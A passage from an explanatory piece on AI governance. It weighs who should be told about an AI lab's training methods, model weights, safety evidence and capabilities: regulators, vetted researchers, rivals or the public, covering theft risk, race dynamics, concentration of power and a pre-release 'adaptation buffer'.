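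| Method | Officials can check the company's claims; thieves gain a target | Experts can look for flaws in training; rivals may hire them | Fewer firms can monopolize AI; careful leaders lose their lead |
| Weights | Officials can run the deepest tests; theft would be very costly | Experts can study the model directly; each copy is another chance of theft | No company controls the model; nobody can recall it or stop its misuse |
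| Safety evidence | More people judge it, though still only a few | Many independent experts judge it; the company has to remove sensitive details | Anyone can criticize it; attackers may find weaknesses |

Giving safety evidence to vetted researchers has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. It addresses Kokotajlo's worry that too few people judge whether the AI is safe, and it doesn't have to help rivals build a stronger model. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model to everyone is the hardest option to defend, because a company can't take them back. Monitored access would give researchers many of the same benefits with much less risk of theft.

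Telling a regulator about a capability largely avoids the concerns about races and public alarm, but it does little about concentrated power. If only the White House knows, disclosure could even make secrecy easier to maintain, as in Kokotajlo's example of the president. Reporting to Congress or an independent agency as well would reduce that danger but could lead to more leaks.

Publishing a method to everyone is usually a bad way to slow a race, but sharing one with a particular rival can be part of a bargain. GovAI's *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which a technological leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. This would be harder to enforce in AI because it is difficult to tell from outside whether a laggard has kept its promise.

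A company can also disclose the same information to different people at different times. Acharya and Delaney suggest using the months before a release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use it. Waiting makes sense for hacking tools. There is a much weaker case for delaying news of how much research AI is doing, because there is no comparable weakness to fix first and regulators would need that news soonest.
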